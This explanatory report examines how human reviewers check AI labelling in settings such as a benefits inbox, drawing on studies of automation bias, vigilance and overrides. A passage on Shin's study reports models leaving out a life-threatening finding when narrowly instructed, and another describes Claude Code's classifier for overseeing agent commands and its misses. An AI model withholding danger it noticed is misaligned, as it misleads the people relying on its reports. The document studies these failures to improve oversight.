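The sorter may also answer a narrow question correctly and leave out something far more important. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested this with 64 written radiology scenarios. Each described a lung nodule, which the model had to assess, and a separate life-threatening finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. Four models received every scenario under each of three instructions.

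When asked to report all significant findings, the models mentioned the dangerous one nearly every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the dangerous finding in 8% of scenarios, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. When told to report only the nodule, none of them ever mentioned it. The same models reported the same finding when asked openly, so inability doesn't explain the omissions.

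Shin also ran 24 of the scenarios on three larger models. Claude Opus 4.8 reported the danger in 83% to 96% of cases under the narrow instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 0% to 9%, and GPT-5 never did, although many of its responses were empty, which left only nine pairs for the ordinary narrow instruction.

These tests come from a single author, who used scenarios built from templates and had two small language models judge the responses. Shin gives GPT-4o's omission rate as 92% in one part of the paper and 80% in another. The exact rates are uncertain, but the drop from nearly every case is so large that this uncertainty matters little.

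The same thing could plausibly happen in an inbox, although none of the scenarios was a customer's message. Suppose a sorter assigns a billing category to each message a company receives. A customer writes that the company has charged her twice and, two lines later, that she has been hurting herself. The sorter returns "duplicate charge". This label is correct, so a reviewer who checks labels will agree with it, and the sorter's measured accuracy will go up. If the refund is automatic, perhaps nobody will read the part about her hurting herself.

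Short responses may make this worse. When Shin asked a single question about the nodule, responses averaged 189 characters and almost never mentioned the danger, while the open responses averaged 1,770. A billing category is only a word or two, and even a model as likely to give a warning as Opus 4.8 can't pass one on if the surrounding software accepts only category names.

The simplest repair is a separate field for anything else a person should know, with an open instruction to fill it in. Shin tested a more thorough repair, using a second model to check the first model's report against each scenario for critical omissions. It recovered all 24 findings that GPT-4o mini had left out. On 24 matched scenarios with no hidden danger, it raised three false alerts, or about 12%. On the journal's 2 million messages a month, that rate would produce around 240,000 false alerts, more than twice the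 estimated number of flags the current sorter raises. With so few scenarios, the true rate could be from about 3% to 32%, so an organisation would need to measure it on its own messages first.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, a model lies by omission if it deliberately withholds information that "would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". An explicit instruction can override the default against this, but context alone can't. So an order to report only the nodule arguably lets the model leave out the collapsed lung, but a request for a detailed work-up does not. GPT-5 therefore seems to have departed from OpenAI's aim when it left out the lung after such a request, unless an omission counts as deliberate only when someone can show it was intended.

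The rule on uncertainty is weaker because context can override it. OpenAI wants a model to express doubt whenever this "would (or should) influence the user's behavior", and more strongly when the stakes are high. The model should normally use words such as "I think" and give percentages only on request, so a team that needs a number to compare with a threshold has to ask for one.

When a case is doubtful, OpenAI generally prefers that a model make its best guess and state its assumption, unless the consequences of a wrong guess would be too serious. In one of its examples, a developer wants translated code and nothing else, and the approved answer states the assumption in a code comment. A sorter that can return only a category has nowhere to state an assumption unless its developer adds a place for one.

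OpenAI does not want its models to contact other people on their own initiative, so a sorter that followed these rules would tell the reviewer about the self-harm but would not ring anyone. It should also prefer actions that people can undo. In an example about clearing out an email account, the approved response offers to archive old promotional messages instead of deleting them.

All of this describes intended behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as partly a target and acknowledges that the company's production models "do not yet fully reflect" it. The rules also change. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an update in August 2026 that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Shin's results are for older models. OpenAI retired GPT-4o and GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026 but made no change to developers' access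 at the time, and Shin could still query both in June. An organisation may keep an old model in its sorter long after the public has stopped using it, so it needs to test the model it actually uses.

### One message with three different notes

Suppose a language model sorted messages in the Universal Credit journal, and a claimant wrote, "Payment's £300 short again. I can't do another month of this. No point ringing after Friday, I won't be here." She may be moving out or thinking of suicide. The model could pass the message on in any of these ways.

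| Version | What the case manager sees above the message |
|---|---|
| Bare label | Payments, routine. |
| Confident reason | Payments, routine. The claimant reports a £300 shortfall and would like a call before Friday. |
| Statement of uncertainty | Payments, possibly urgent. "I won't be here" could refer to a move or to suicide. Earlier messages about moving would make this routine. Without them, treat it as urgent. |

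When the AI gives only a label, the review depends on how carefully the case manager reads the message. They may well notice the last sentence, since they haven't been given an interpretation of it.

The confident reason is worse than no reason. It starts with the £300 shortfall, which is true and easy to confirm in the message, but then presents a possible sign of suicide as a preference about phone calls. A case manager who has just confirmed the shortfall has little cause to look further, and one who reads only the note cannot discover the problem.

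The statement of uncertainty quotes the words that matter and tells the case manager how to settle the question quickly, by looking through the claimant's earlier messages. If the model saw only the current message, as DWP's current tool does, those earlier messages would be new evidence. None of these experiments tested a note quite like this. The arguments for and against in Palod and colleagues' study come closest, and their benefit was uncertain.

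The note is also useless until someone opens the message, so the model's doubt has to affect the message's place in the queue. Suppose the model's estimate of the chance of a real risk to life is 5%, so "routine" is by far the more likely label. If missing a real risk is 1,000 times as bad as spending time on a review, and the case manager would recognise the risk in half of such messages, any message with a chance above 0.2% is worth reviewing. This message is far above that and should be near the top of the list on Friday morning.

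Notes like this take time to read, and case managers would probably learn to skip them if the sorter attached one to every payment query. *PaperTrail* cites an experiment in which marking a model's uncertainty word by word made people rely less on wrong answers, but often slowed them down and did not reliably improve their judgement of when to rely on the model. The sorter should attach such notes only to messages where the answer would change what the case manager does next.

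## Why reviewers agree with labels that are wrong

Counting how often reviewers agree with the sorter reveals very little about how well they review. Suppose the sorter labels 1,000 items and gets 970 right. A perfect reviewer changes the 30 wrong labels and so agrees 97% of the time. A reviewer who catches only ten of the mistakes agrees 99% of the time, and one who accepts everything without reading it agrees 100% of the time.

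A lower figure is no easier to interpret. If e is the share of labels that are wrong, c is the error-catch rate and w is the share of correct labels that the reviewer wrongly changes, then

agreement = 1 − e × c − (1 − e) × w

A reviewer who catches none of the 30 mistakes and wrongly changes 30 correct labels also agrees 97% of the time, the same as the perfect reviewer. An organisation can't separate c from w using agreement alone, so it has to measure the error-catch rate directly, using items whose correct label it already knows.

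Even the error-catch rate can mislead if it counts false alarms and misses together. In the journal example, the sorter gets 92,300 labels wrong each month, of which 88,240 are false alarms and 4,060 are urgent messages it missed. Case managers who corrected every false alarm but caught none of the misses would have an error-catch rate of 95.6%. Their agreement rate would be within about 0.2 percentage points of a perfect team's.

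Psychologists have studied three main reasons why people overlook wrong labels: they rely on automated advice when they should check it, their attention fades, and they tend to miss things that rarely occur. These often happen together, but they have different remedies.

### Relying on the label

Automation bias means following an automated suggestion when other available evidence shows it is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person follows incorrect advice, as when a case manager treats a routine payment question as urgent because it is labelled red. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem that the software did not flag, such as a message about suicide. Omissions are much more dangerous in an inbox, and they may also be more likely. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, automation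 bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal, and a missing flag amounts to much the same advice.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the founding experiment on complacency, which means checking an automated system less than one should. Forty people operated a flight simulator on a PC in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while software watched for malfunctions, and they had to notice any malfunction the software missed. The software's detection rate stayed constant for some people, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose software had a constant detection rate were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose software alternated.

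When monitoring was the only task, people noticed failures very efficiently, and the software's reliability made no difference. So steady automation seems to have made people miss failures by letting them turn to their other work. Case managers have a lot of other work, and the journal's flags come from one model whose reliability may not change much from week to week.

This suggests setting aside time in which case managers do nothing but read unflagged messages. At a minute each, 100 messages would take an hour and 40 minutes. Staff have to read these messages anyway, so the main drawback is that phone calls and payments wait during that time. Using a worse sorter to keep people alert would not solve the problem. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a study in which people caught more failures when automation was less reliable, but still detected errors less well than people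 working manually.

Experts also follow wrong advice on work they know well. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They first worked alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. About half of the AI's results were highly accurate and the rest contained substantial errors. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum that one kind of DNA test requires.

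In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted judgements, or about 7%, an expert who had been right without the AI followed it to the wrong side of that line. In another 29, the AI led an expert from a wrong answer to a right one. The average error across all estimates still fell from about 14 percentage points to 12, so the AI helped overall.

The 7% is easy to misread because it is a share of all judgements, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. If the AI was wrong and the expert initially right in, say, 140 cases, the AI misled experts in 27% of them. But some experts would have changed their answers after two weeks even without AI, and the study had no group that repeated the task without it. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier medical studies with rates of 6% to 11%, and a meta-analysis in which wrong advice raised the likelihood of an incorrect clinical judgement by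 26%.

Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI misled experts 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. Their average error in these cases was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but the cases were so few and the errors so widely scattered that the difference could be chance. The evidence that people relied on the AI more when hurried is stronger. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it), average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54. More experienced people relied on the AI less. People relied on it more when they felt confident in the answer they gave with its help, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor reason to skip a second check.

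### Experts doing their own work

Some researchers think that experiments exaggerate automation bias because the participants have little reason to care. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, count nine studies that found automation bias, though they list one twice, and four that did not. Many of the studies that found it asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to make judgements unrelated to their lives, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers earn more by finishing quickly. Two other studies used people with medical training but gave them tasks outside their jobs.

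The evidence of bias was much weaker in the three studies where experts did realistic work. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own field. This is good news for DWP, whose case managers know the benefit system and answer real claimants.

But it compares a handful of studies that also differed in many other ways. Ziadeh and Knoche point out that the studies that found bias more often asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging a present fact. Motivation also helps less when a case manager only skims an unflagged message. Ziadeh and Knoche warn that searching through text or images can tire people, who may then look only at what the AI has highlighted.

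### Judging before seeing the label

If the label sways people, an organisation can ask them to decide before they see it. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance. Ziadeh and Knoche conclude from several studies that people rely on AI more when they see its recommendation before forming a view, and that forming a view first can lead to more accurate decisions. The pathology experts' results are a poor test of this remedy, because although the experts gave their own estimates first, they did so two weeks earlier and would hardly have remembered them.

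For inbox work, no published studies appear to measure how many more errors this would catch or how long it would take. A rough calculation shows that the time spent per extra catch depends heavily on how much the catch rate rises. Suppose recording a judgement adds five seconds to each of the 1,895,820 unflagged journal messages, and raises the share of missed urgent messages that case managers notice from 40% to 60%. It would take about 2,630 extra hours a month and catch 812 more urgent messages, or a little over three hours for each one. That seems a small amount of time to spend to catch a message about suicide. If the catch rate rose by only two points, each extra catch would take over 32 hours.

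The journal apparently has no way to confirm that a message is ordinary, and recording the judgement would also make up for that. If a case manager marks a message "can wait" before seeing the label, somebody can at least check that decision later.

A cheaper version hides the label on only some items. Suppose 20,000 unflagged messages are mixed with flagged messages in the same neutral grey, so that case managers can't infer the label from the colour. They mark 26 of the unflagged messages as urgent. In a similar set of 20,000 with the usual display, they mark 13. If most of those judgements are right, the usual display roughly halves their catch rate. This too seems to be untested in inboxes, and it would be hard to do in practice because flagged messages still have to be near the top of the queue, where their position can give away the label.

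### Attention that fades

During the Second World War, British airmen watched radar screens on long flights over the Bay of Biscay, looking for the faint marks that indicated German submarines. Although they were well trained and had good reason to pay attention, they missed more marks the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked for research into the problem, and Norman Mackworth responded with the Clock Test, a laboratory task that simulated a radar display. *Vigilance and Target Detection* summarises his results, published in 1948. Accuracy fell by about 10% after 30 minutes, then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. In many later experiments, the full decline occurred within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

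People may miss more signals because they have become worse at telling them from other events, or because they have become less willing to report them. Researchers can tell which by looking at false alarms. If people report fewer real signals and also raise fewer false alarms, they have probably become more cautious about reporting. *Vigilance and Target Detection* concludes that people often do become more cautious, perhaps because they learn how rare the signals are. They seem to become worse at detecting signals mainly in very demanding tasks, where signals are hard to distinguish, events come quickly or people have to hold a lot in memory.

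A case manager who has read 80 routine messages may fully understand an ambiguous phrase and still decide that it's probably nothing. Rest might not change that decision. Making doubt easy to express might help more, for example with a button that asks a colleague for a quick second opinion.

It is unclear whether inbox work produces the classic decline in vigilance. Mackworth's signals were brief, whereas a message stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. In some experiments, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. Other complex tasks made the decline worse. Performance tends to fall faster when events come quickly, so a content moderator who judges a post every few seconds is closer to Mackworth's conditions than a case manager who writes replies between messages.

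### Rare things are easy to miss

Even a rested reviewer with no automated advice to follow may miss urgent messages simply because they are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* credits Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues with being the first in visual cognition to explore this problem, in 2005. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. The targets were no harder to see, but people had apparently become too quick to decide that nothing was there.

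Professionals also miss rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though rarity is only one of the difficulties they face. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) suggests that inattention is a large part of the problem. The researchers had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and studied how often their minds wandered. Even at 10%, targets were far more common than they would be among the unflagged messages a case manager sees.

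In the journal example, one in 467 unflagged messages is urgent, or about 0.2%, compared with 15.3% of flagged messages. Urgent messages are therefore rarer in the unflagged group than cancers are in breast screening, where *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives a likely figure of three or four per 1,000 women. By moving most urgent messages into the flagged group, the sorter makes the remaining ones harder for people to find.

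A better sorter would make missed urgent messages even rarer. If case managers notice 40% of the 4,060 messages the sorter misses, 2,436 go unnoticed. If the sorter's recall rises to 95%, it misses only 1,000, or about one in every 1,900 unflagged messages. Even if case managers then notice only 20% of those, the number that go unnoticed falls to 800. The better sorter is clearly worth having, but case managers would now catch 200 urgent messages instead of 1,624. An organisation that still cited the 40% catch rate as its safeguard would greatly overstate the protection that human review provides.

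The effect is difficult to reduce. *Individual differences* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slowing people's responses and having two people search together. People detected more rare targets only when the researchers inserted bursts of trials in which targets were common and told them whether each answer was right. This also increased false alarms. A case manager might similarly start the day with ten old messages, half of them urgent, and learn the correct answer after each. At 30 seconds a message, this would take five minutes, plus the time spent on extra false alarms.

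Other remedies have had mixed results. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people read every case, roughly doubling the work. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, but a target's frequency still had more influence than its reward. These are all studies of people searching pictures. Messages may be easier if the reviewer reads far enough, since a sentence like "I have nowhere to sleep" is not hidden among other shapes.

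### One dangerous command among many prompts

All three causes were probably at work in a large experiment by Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Its programming tool, Claude Code, traditionally asked the user for permission before running a command. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that a classifier would make these decisions by default on most individual and team plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) presents the evidence for the change.

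A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

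Anthropic's counts imply the rest of this table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The commands that the classifier allowed are the most relevant to an inbox, because they resemble the items that the sorter did not flag. Testers refused only six of those 116 commands, or about 5%, compared with 15% of the ones the classifier blocked. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. Having a person review every command after the classifier would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943.

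Testers also did worse as they saw more prompts. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Their attention may have faded, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so those who saw it late may instead have come to expect harmless prompts. Shorter sessions would help less than these figures suggest, because if all the testers had performed at the early rate, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143 and still missed five out of six.

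One reason for caution about the numbers is that Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product. Another is that the testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistake could not have harmed them, although knowing they were being evaluated might have made them more careful. The classifier also did somewhat worse on real cases. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. That article says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and the August announcement still recommends that people review such changes themselves.

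Approving commands also differs from sorting mail. A programmer who refuses a command interrupts their own work, whereas a case manager who finds an urgent message is doing their job. Recognizing that a command will delete the wrong files also takes technical knowledge, while understanding that someone has nowhere to sleep takes very little. The 13.6% is therefore not a sound estimate for case managers. The experiment is better evidence that an approval step can be in constant use and still be almost useless.

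### Fewer and weightier decisions

Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign of reflexive clicking, but a careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were safe. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which is stronger evidence. A plan covers a whole piece of work and comes up less often, so people may read it properly.

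Users may also reject a plan that is safe but isn't what they wanted, and Anthropic did not put known errors into plans to see how many people would notice. The 39% therefore suggests that users engage with plans, but it doesn't measure what share of errors they catch. As for time, Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, but these users had chosen to adopt it and may have differed from the rest.

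An inbox could combine small decisions and still leave the final one to a person. If a claimant has sent five messages in a week, the case manager could see them together and decide whether the claimant needs help today. This would replace five quick judgements with one whose consequences are obvious, and it may reveal a problem that no single message makes clear. It would also take longer than glancing at five labels, and it would need testing with messages whose urgency is already known.

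### Checking the wrong thing

The reviewers discussed so far mostly failed because they did not look. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found that people can also look, run checks and confidently miss the error. They gave 36 programmers six short tasks each, which an AI coding agent completed. Some of the agent's code was correct, some visibly failed the automatic checks, and some had a "silent" defect that the checks did not detect. The researchers told the programmers in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

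The programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although the groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Laziness explains few of the failures. In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmer did something beyond the compulsory check. But in 23 of those, the extra check was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, the code had to add up a customer's charges, and the faulty version ignored refunds. Running the example again might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Five programmers produced evidence of a defect and did not realise what it meant.

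Tasks took 10.8 minutes on average when people recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of those five extra minutes must have gone on repairs, so the difference is an upper estimate of the extra time needed for more careful checking. People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better indicator of whether they had caught the defect than their confidence was. Among the 16 programmers who caught one silent defect and missed another, the thoroughness rating was almost a point higher for the one they caught.

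Seeing the AI fail may have made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

The second half of the experiment was more promising. After seeing which of their first three solutions had worked, the programmers fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. Practice may account for some of this improvement. They were no more likely to run extra checks than before, but more of their checks addressed what the task required, and they were better at recognising the defects these revealed.

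A case manager who asks "Is this label right?" is likely to look for evidence that the label fits. If a message labelled "Payments" mentions a payment, the label looks fine. To answer "Could this person come to harm before Monday?", the case manager has to look for a sentence that would make the label wrong.

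## When overriding the AI improves the result

A reviewer's changes improve a queue only if they correct more labels than they spoil. With e, c and w as in the agreement formula (the share of wrong labels, the error-catch rate and the share of correct labels wrongly changed), across N items

net value of overriding = N × [e × c − (1 − e) × w]

Suppose the sorter labels 1,000 items and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer who fixes 60% of the errors corrects 30 labels. If they also change 4% of the 950 correct labels, they introduce 38 new errors, leaving 8 more wrong labels than if nobody had reviewed the queue. To break even, this reviewer could change no more than about 3.2% of the correct labels.

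The limit gets tighter as the sorter improves. With only 10 wrong labels in 1,000, the same reviewer corrects 6 and can spoil at most 6 of the other 990, or 0.6%, without making the result worse. When there are only two possible labels, overriding improves the result if more than half of all overrides are right. In the first example, 30 of 68 were right, which is less than half.

This count gives every label equal weight, which makes it a very poor way to judge the Universal Credit journal. In the running example, 88,240 of the 104,180 messages flagged each month are false alarms. If case managers removed every red flag without reading the messages, they would correct 88,240 labels and make 15,940 correct ones wrong. This would be a large net gain by the formula, even though it would be disastrous for claimants.

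Adding flags has the opposite problem. Suppose case managers notice 40% of the 4,060 urgent messages that the sorter missed, but also flag 0.5% of the ordinary ones. They correct 1,624 labels and introduce about 9,460 errors. By the formula, they should stop, but the added flags are worth having if a miss does more than about six times as much harm as a false alarm. An organisation therefore needs to calculate the value of added and removed flags separately, and weight each mistake by the harm it does.

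### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

The best-known evidence for human overrides comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool scores each report's risk from 1 to 20. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used a technical fault that had made the tool display some wrong scores. Screeners were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval.

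The screeners had evidence besides the score, including the caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice when a score looked odd. Case managers are in a similar position only if they read the whole message rather than just a summary. But the result shows only a difference in tendency, not what share of the wrong scores the screeners caught or how many correct ones they ignored.

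In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) studied four years of decisions made with the same tool. Following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap in investigation rates between reports about Black children and reports about white children. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9%. In interviews, workers said they considered the family's whole situation and allowed for the tool's known limits.

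The effect on accuracy was less clear, partly because nobody knows the correct decision for each report. The tool predicts whether a child will later be removed from home, which depends on the authorities' decisions as well as on danger to the child. A screener who overrides a high score may therefore be right even if the prediction would have come true.

### Nurses and a model predict the same thing

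At the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, emergency nurses recorded during triage whether they expected each patient to be admitted, and researchers compared their predictions with a machine learning model's. Epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025) gives the results for 46,912 visits. The nurses were right 81.6% of the time and the model 85.4%. Of the patients who were later admitted, the nurses identified 64.8% and the model 70.8%.

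Nobody overrode the model in this study, but its figures show that always replacing the model's answers with the nurses' would have raised errors from 146 to 184 per 1,000 visits. When two yes-or-no predictions differ, exactly one is right, so the model must have been right in 38 more of the disagreements than the nurses. If they disagreed on 150 of the 1,000 visits, for example, the model would have been right in 94 and the nurses in 56. Overriding would help only if the nurses could tell which disagreements they were right about.

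Adding the nurses' admission predictions to the model's brought no significant gain in accuracy, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*. The nurses apparently knew little about likely admissions that the model's predictions didn't already reflect. The comparison favored the model, though, because its developers had trained it on 1.8 million earlier visits specifically to predict admissions. A triage nurse's main job is to decide who needs attention now, and the study didn't test whether the model would have done that better.

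### Refusing advice that is right

Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgement, sometimes despite evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

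Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and 702 members of the public of similar age who had been to university. Participants had seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. On the easier trials with AI advice, the public followed wrong advice 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time.

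These figures may exaggerate how much bigger a problem aversion is than automation bias, because they seem to include trials in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. Someone who was right from the start and kept their answer when the AI agreed would then count as averse to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues describe selecting trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer. But the public's percentages are based on 1,592 trials, and 702 people doing five easy trials each, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, would produce only about 1,560 trials with AI advice.

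Better denominators change the picture considerably.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all easy AI trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong advice when the advice was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Kept their first answer and the advice was right, as a share of all easy AI trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Kept a wrong first answer despite right advice (rough estimate) | 80% | 51% |

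The second row comes from a statistical model that Kahn and colleagues fitted to the trials with wrong advice. The last row is a reconstruction. The public received right advice in about 796 of their 1,592 trials and kept their first answer in 718 of those, so they switched in about 78. In the practice rounds, they identified 52% of aircraft correctly. If their first answers in the experiment were about as accurate, roughly 380 of the 796 first answers were wrong, and they refused the right advice in about 80% of those cases. The cadets, who got 77% right in practice, refused it in about half of the cases where their first answer was wrong. The practice rounds had no time limit, so these estimates could be some way off, but they suggest that the cadets were better than the public at accepting right advice as well as at resisting wrong advice.

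Rejecting the advice was also reasonable here, because the AI was right in only half of the trials, no better than a coin toss, although participants did not know this. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested (8.5% compared with 4.6%). Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Giving more weight to well-tested advisers would be sensible with real systems, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to accuracy.

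It is hard to tell whether training made the cadets better, because the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets were better at the task to begin with. Their advantage in resisting wrong advice remained after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may have refused the advice simply because they were confident in their first answer, rather than because they particularly distrusted the AI.

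### Who is right when they differ?

Urgency is often a matter of opinion. *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Sentinel, an AI system that sorts the blood pressure, oxygen and weight readings that patients with chronic illnesses send from home. Sentinel uses Claude Opus 4.6 to look through a patient's records, then rates the reading as an emergency, urgent, something to monitor or not an issue. Six clinicians also rated 500 readings, with three rating each one.

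On average, two clinicians who rated the same reading chose the same level only 59.7% of the time, and all three agreed on 42.8% of readings. Clinicians who saw a reading again repeated their earlier rating about 76% of the time. Sentinel's ratings matched those of individual clinicians 62.1% of the time, slightly more often than clinicians' ratings matched each other. So when a clinician overrides Sentinel, there is a fair chance that a second clinician would disagree with the override.

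Kim and colleagues used the majority's rating as the standard for the 467 readings that had one. Sentinel rated 105 of these too high and 38 too low. Two physicians then re-examined the 17 most severe over-ratings, in which Sentinel's rating was at least two levels above the majority's. They eventually decided that Sentinel's rating was justified in 11 cases and debatable in 6, and sided with the majority in none.

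One of the 17 was an 87-year-old woman who weighed 72.05 kg. The majority considered this not an issue, but Sentinel found that she had left hospital the day before and gained more than 5 kg in about two days, which can mean fluid retention. It rated the reading urgent. One physician agreed and the other called it an emergency. A reviewer who overrode Sentinel would have moved her to the bottom of the list.

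This is decent evidence that a majority of clinicians can be wrong, but weaker evidence that Sentinel is right. The two physicians knew the earlier ratings and could read Sentinel's reasoning, which may have persuaded them. Before they discussed the cases, one had sided with the majority twice and the other once. Kim and colleagues also don't report a similar review of the 38 readings that Sentinel rated too low. Re-examining only the cases that the AI rated higher than people did can show that the higher ratings were justified, but it can't reveal any patients whom the AI rated too low.

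The majority considered 104 readings urgent or emergencies, and Sentinel rated 12 of them below urgent. In Kim and colleagues' results, one nurse practitioner caught 95% of the readings needing action and Sentinel caught 90.9%, which contradicts their claim that Sentinel detected such readings more reliably than every individual clinician. That nurse practitioner also over-rated a third of readings. AnsibleHealth, which runs Sentinel, paid for the study, and the company's founder conceived it.

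The clinicians worked from a prepared summary and typically spent 7 to 28 seconds on a reading. A clinician who had looked through the records as Sentinel did might have made better decisions about when to override it. When an AI has gathered more evidence than the reviewer, the reviewer should probably look at that evidence before changing the label.

### Which cases should people decide?

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) could measure the value of human judgement more cleanly because they used statements already labelled true or false. They asked 1,501 people to check 30 statements each from a database built on Wikipedia. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance to win $20. Beside each statement, they saw a calibrated estimate of the probability that it was true, which the researchers had produced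 using GPT-4o without internet access.

Let x be the AI's probability and V(x) the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see it. Simply following the AI gives an accuracy of x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. People should therefore decide only when

V(x) > max(x, 1 − x)

This was true for probabilities between 33% and 69%. Splitting the statements into three bands shows how the value of human judgement changes with the AI's confidence.

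| AI's average probability that the statement is true | Correct if people follow the AI | Correct when people decide | Gain or loss per 100 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | −3 |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | +7 |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | −2 |

The figures for people are estimates from the first experiment, and a second experiment with new participants largely confirmed them. People noticeably improved the results when the AI was unsure and made them slightly worse when it was confident.

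The second experiment compared several ways of dividing the work.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| The AI decides confident cases, and people decide the rest without seeing its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI decides confident cases, and people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

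(The figure for the AI alone is a calculation from the database.) Showing people the AI's probability helped when they had to decide every case. When the AI handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability on the rest added only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. An organisation that sends only uncertain items to people could therefore hide the sorter's label on them with almost no loss in performance, so that reviewers could judge without being influenced by it.

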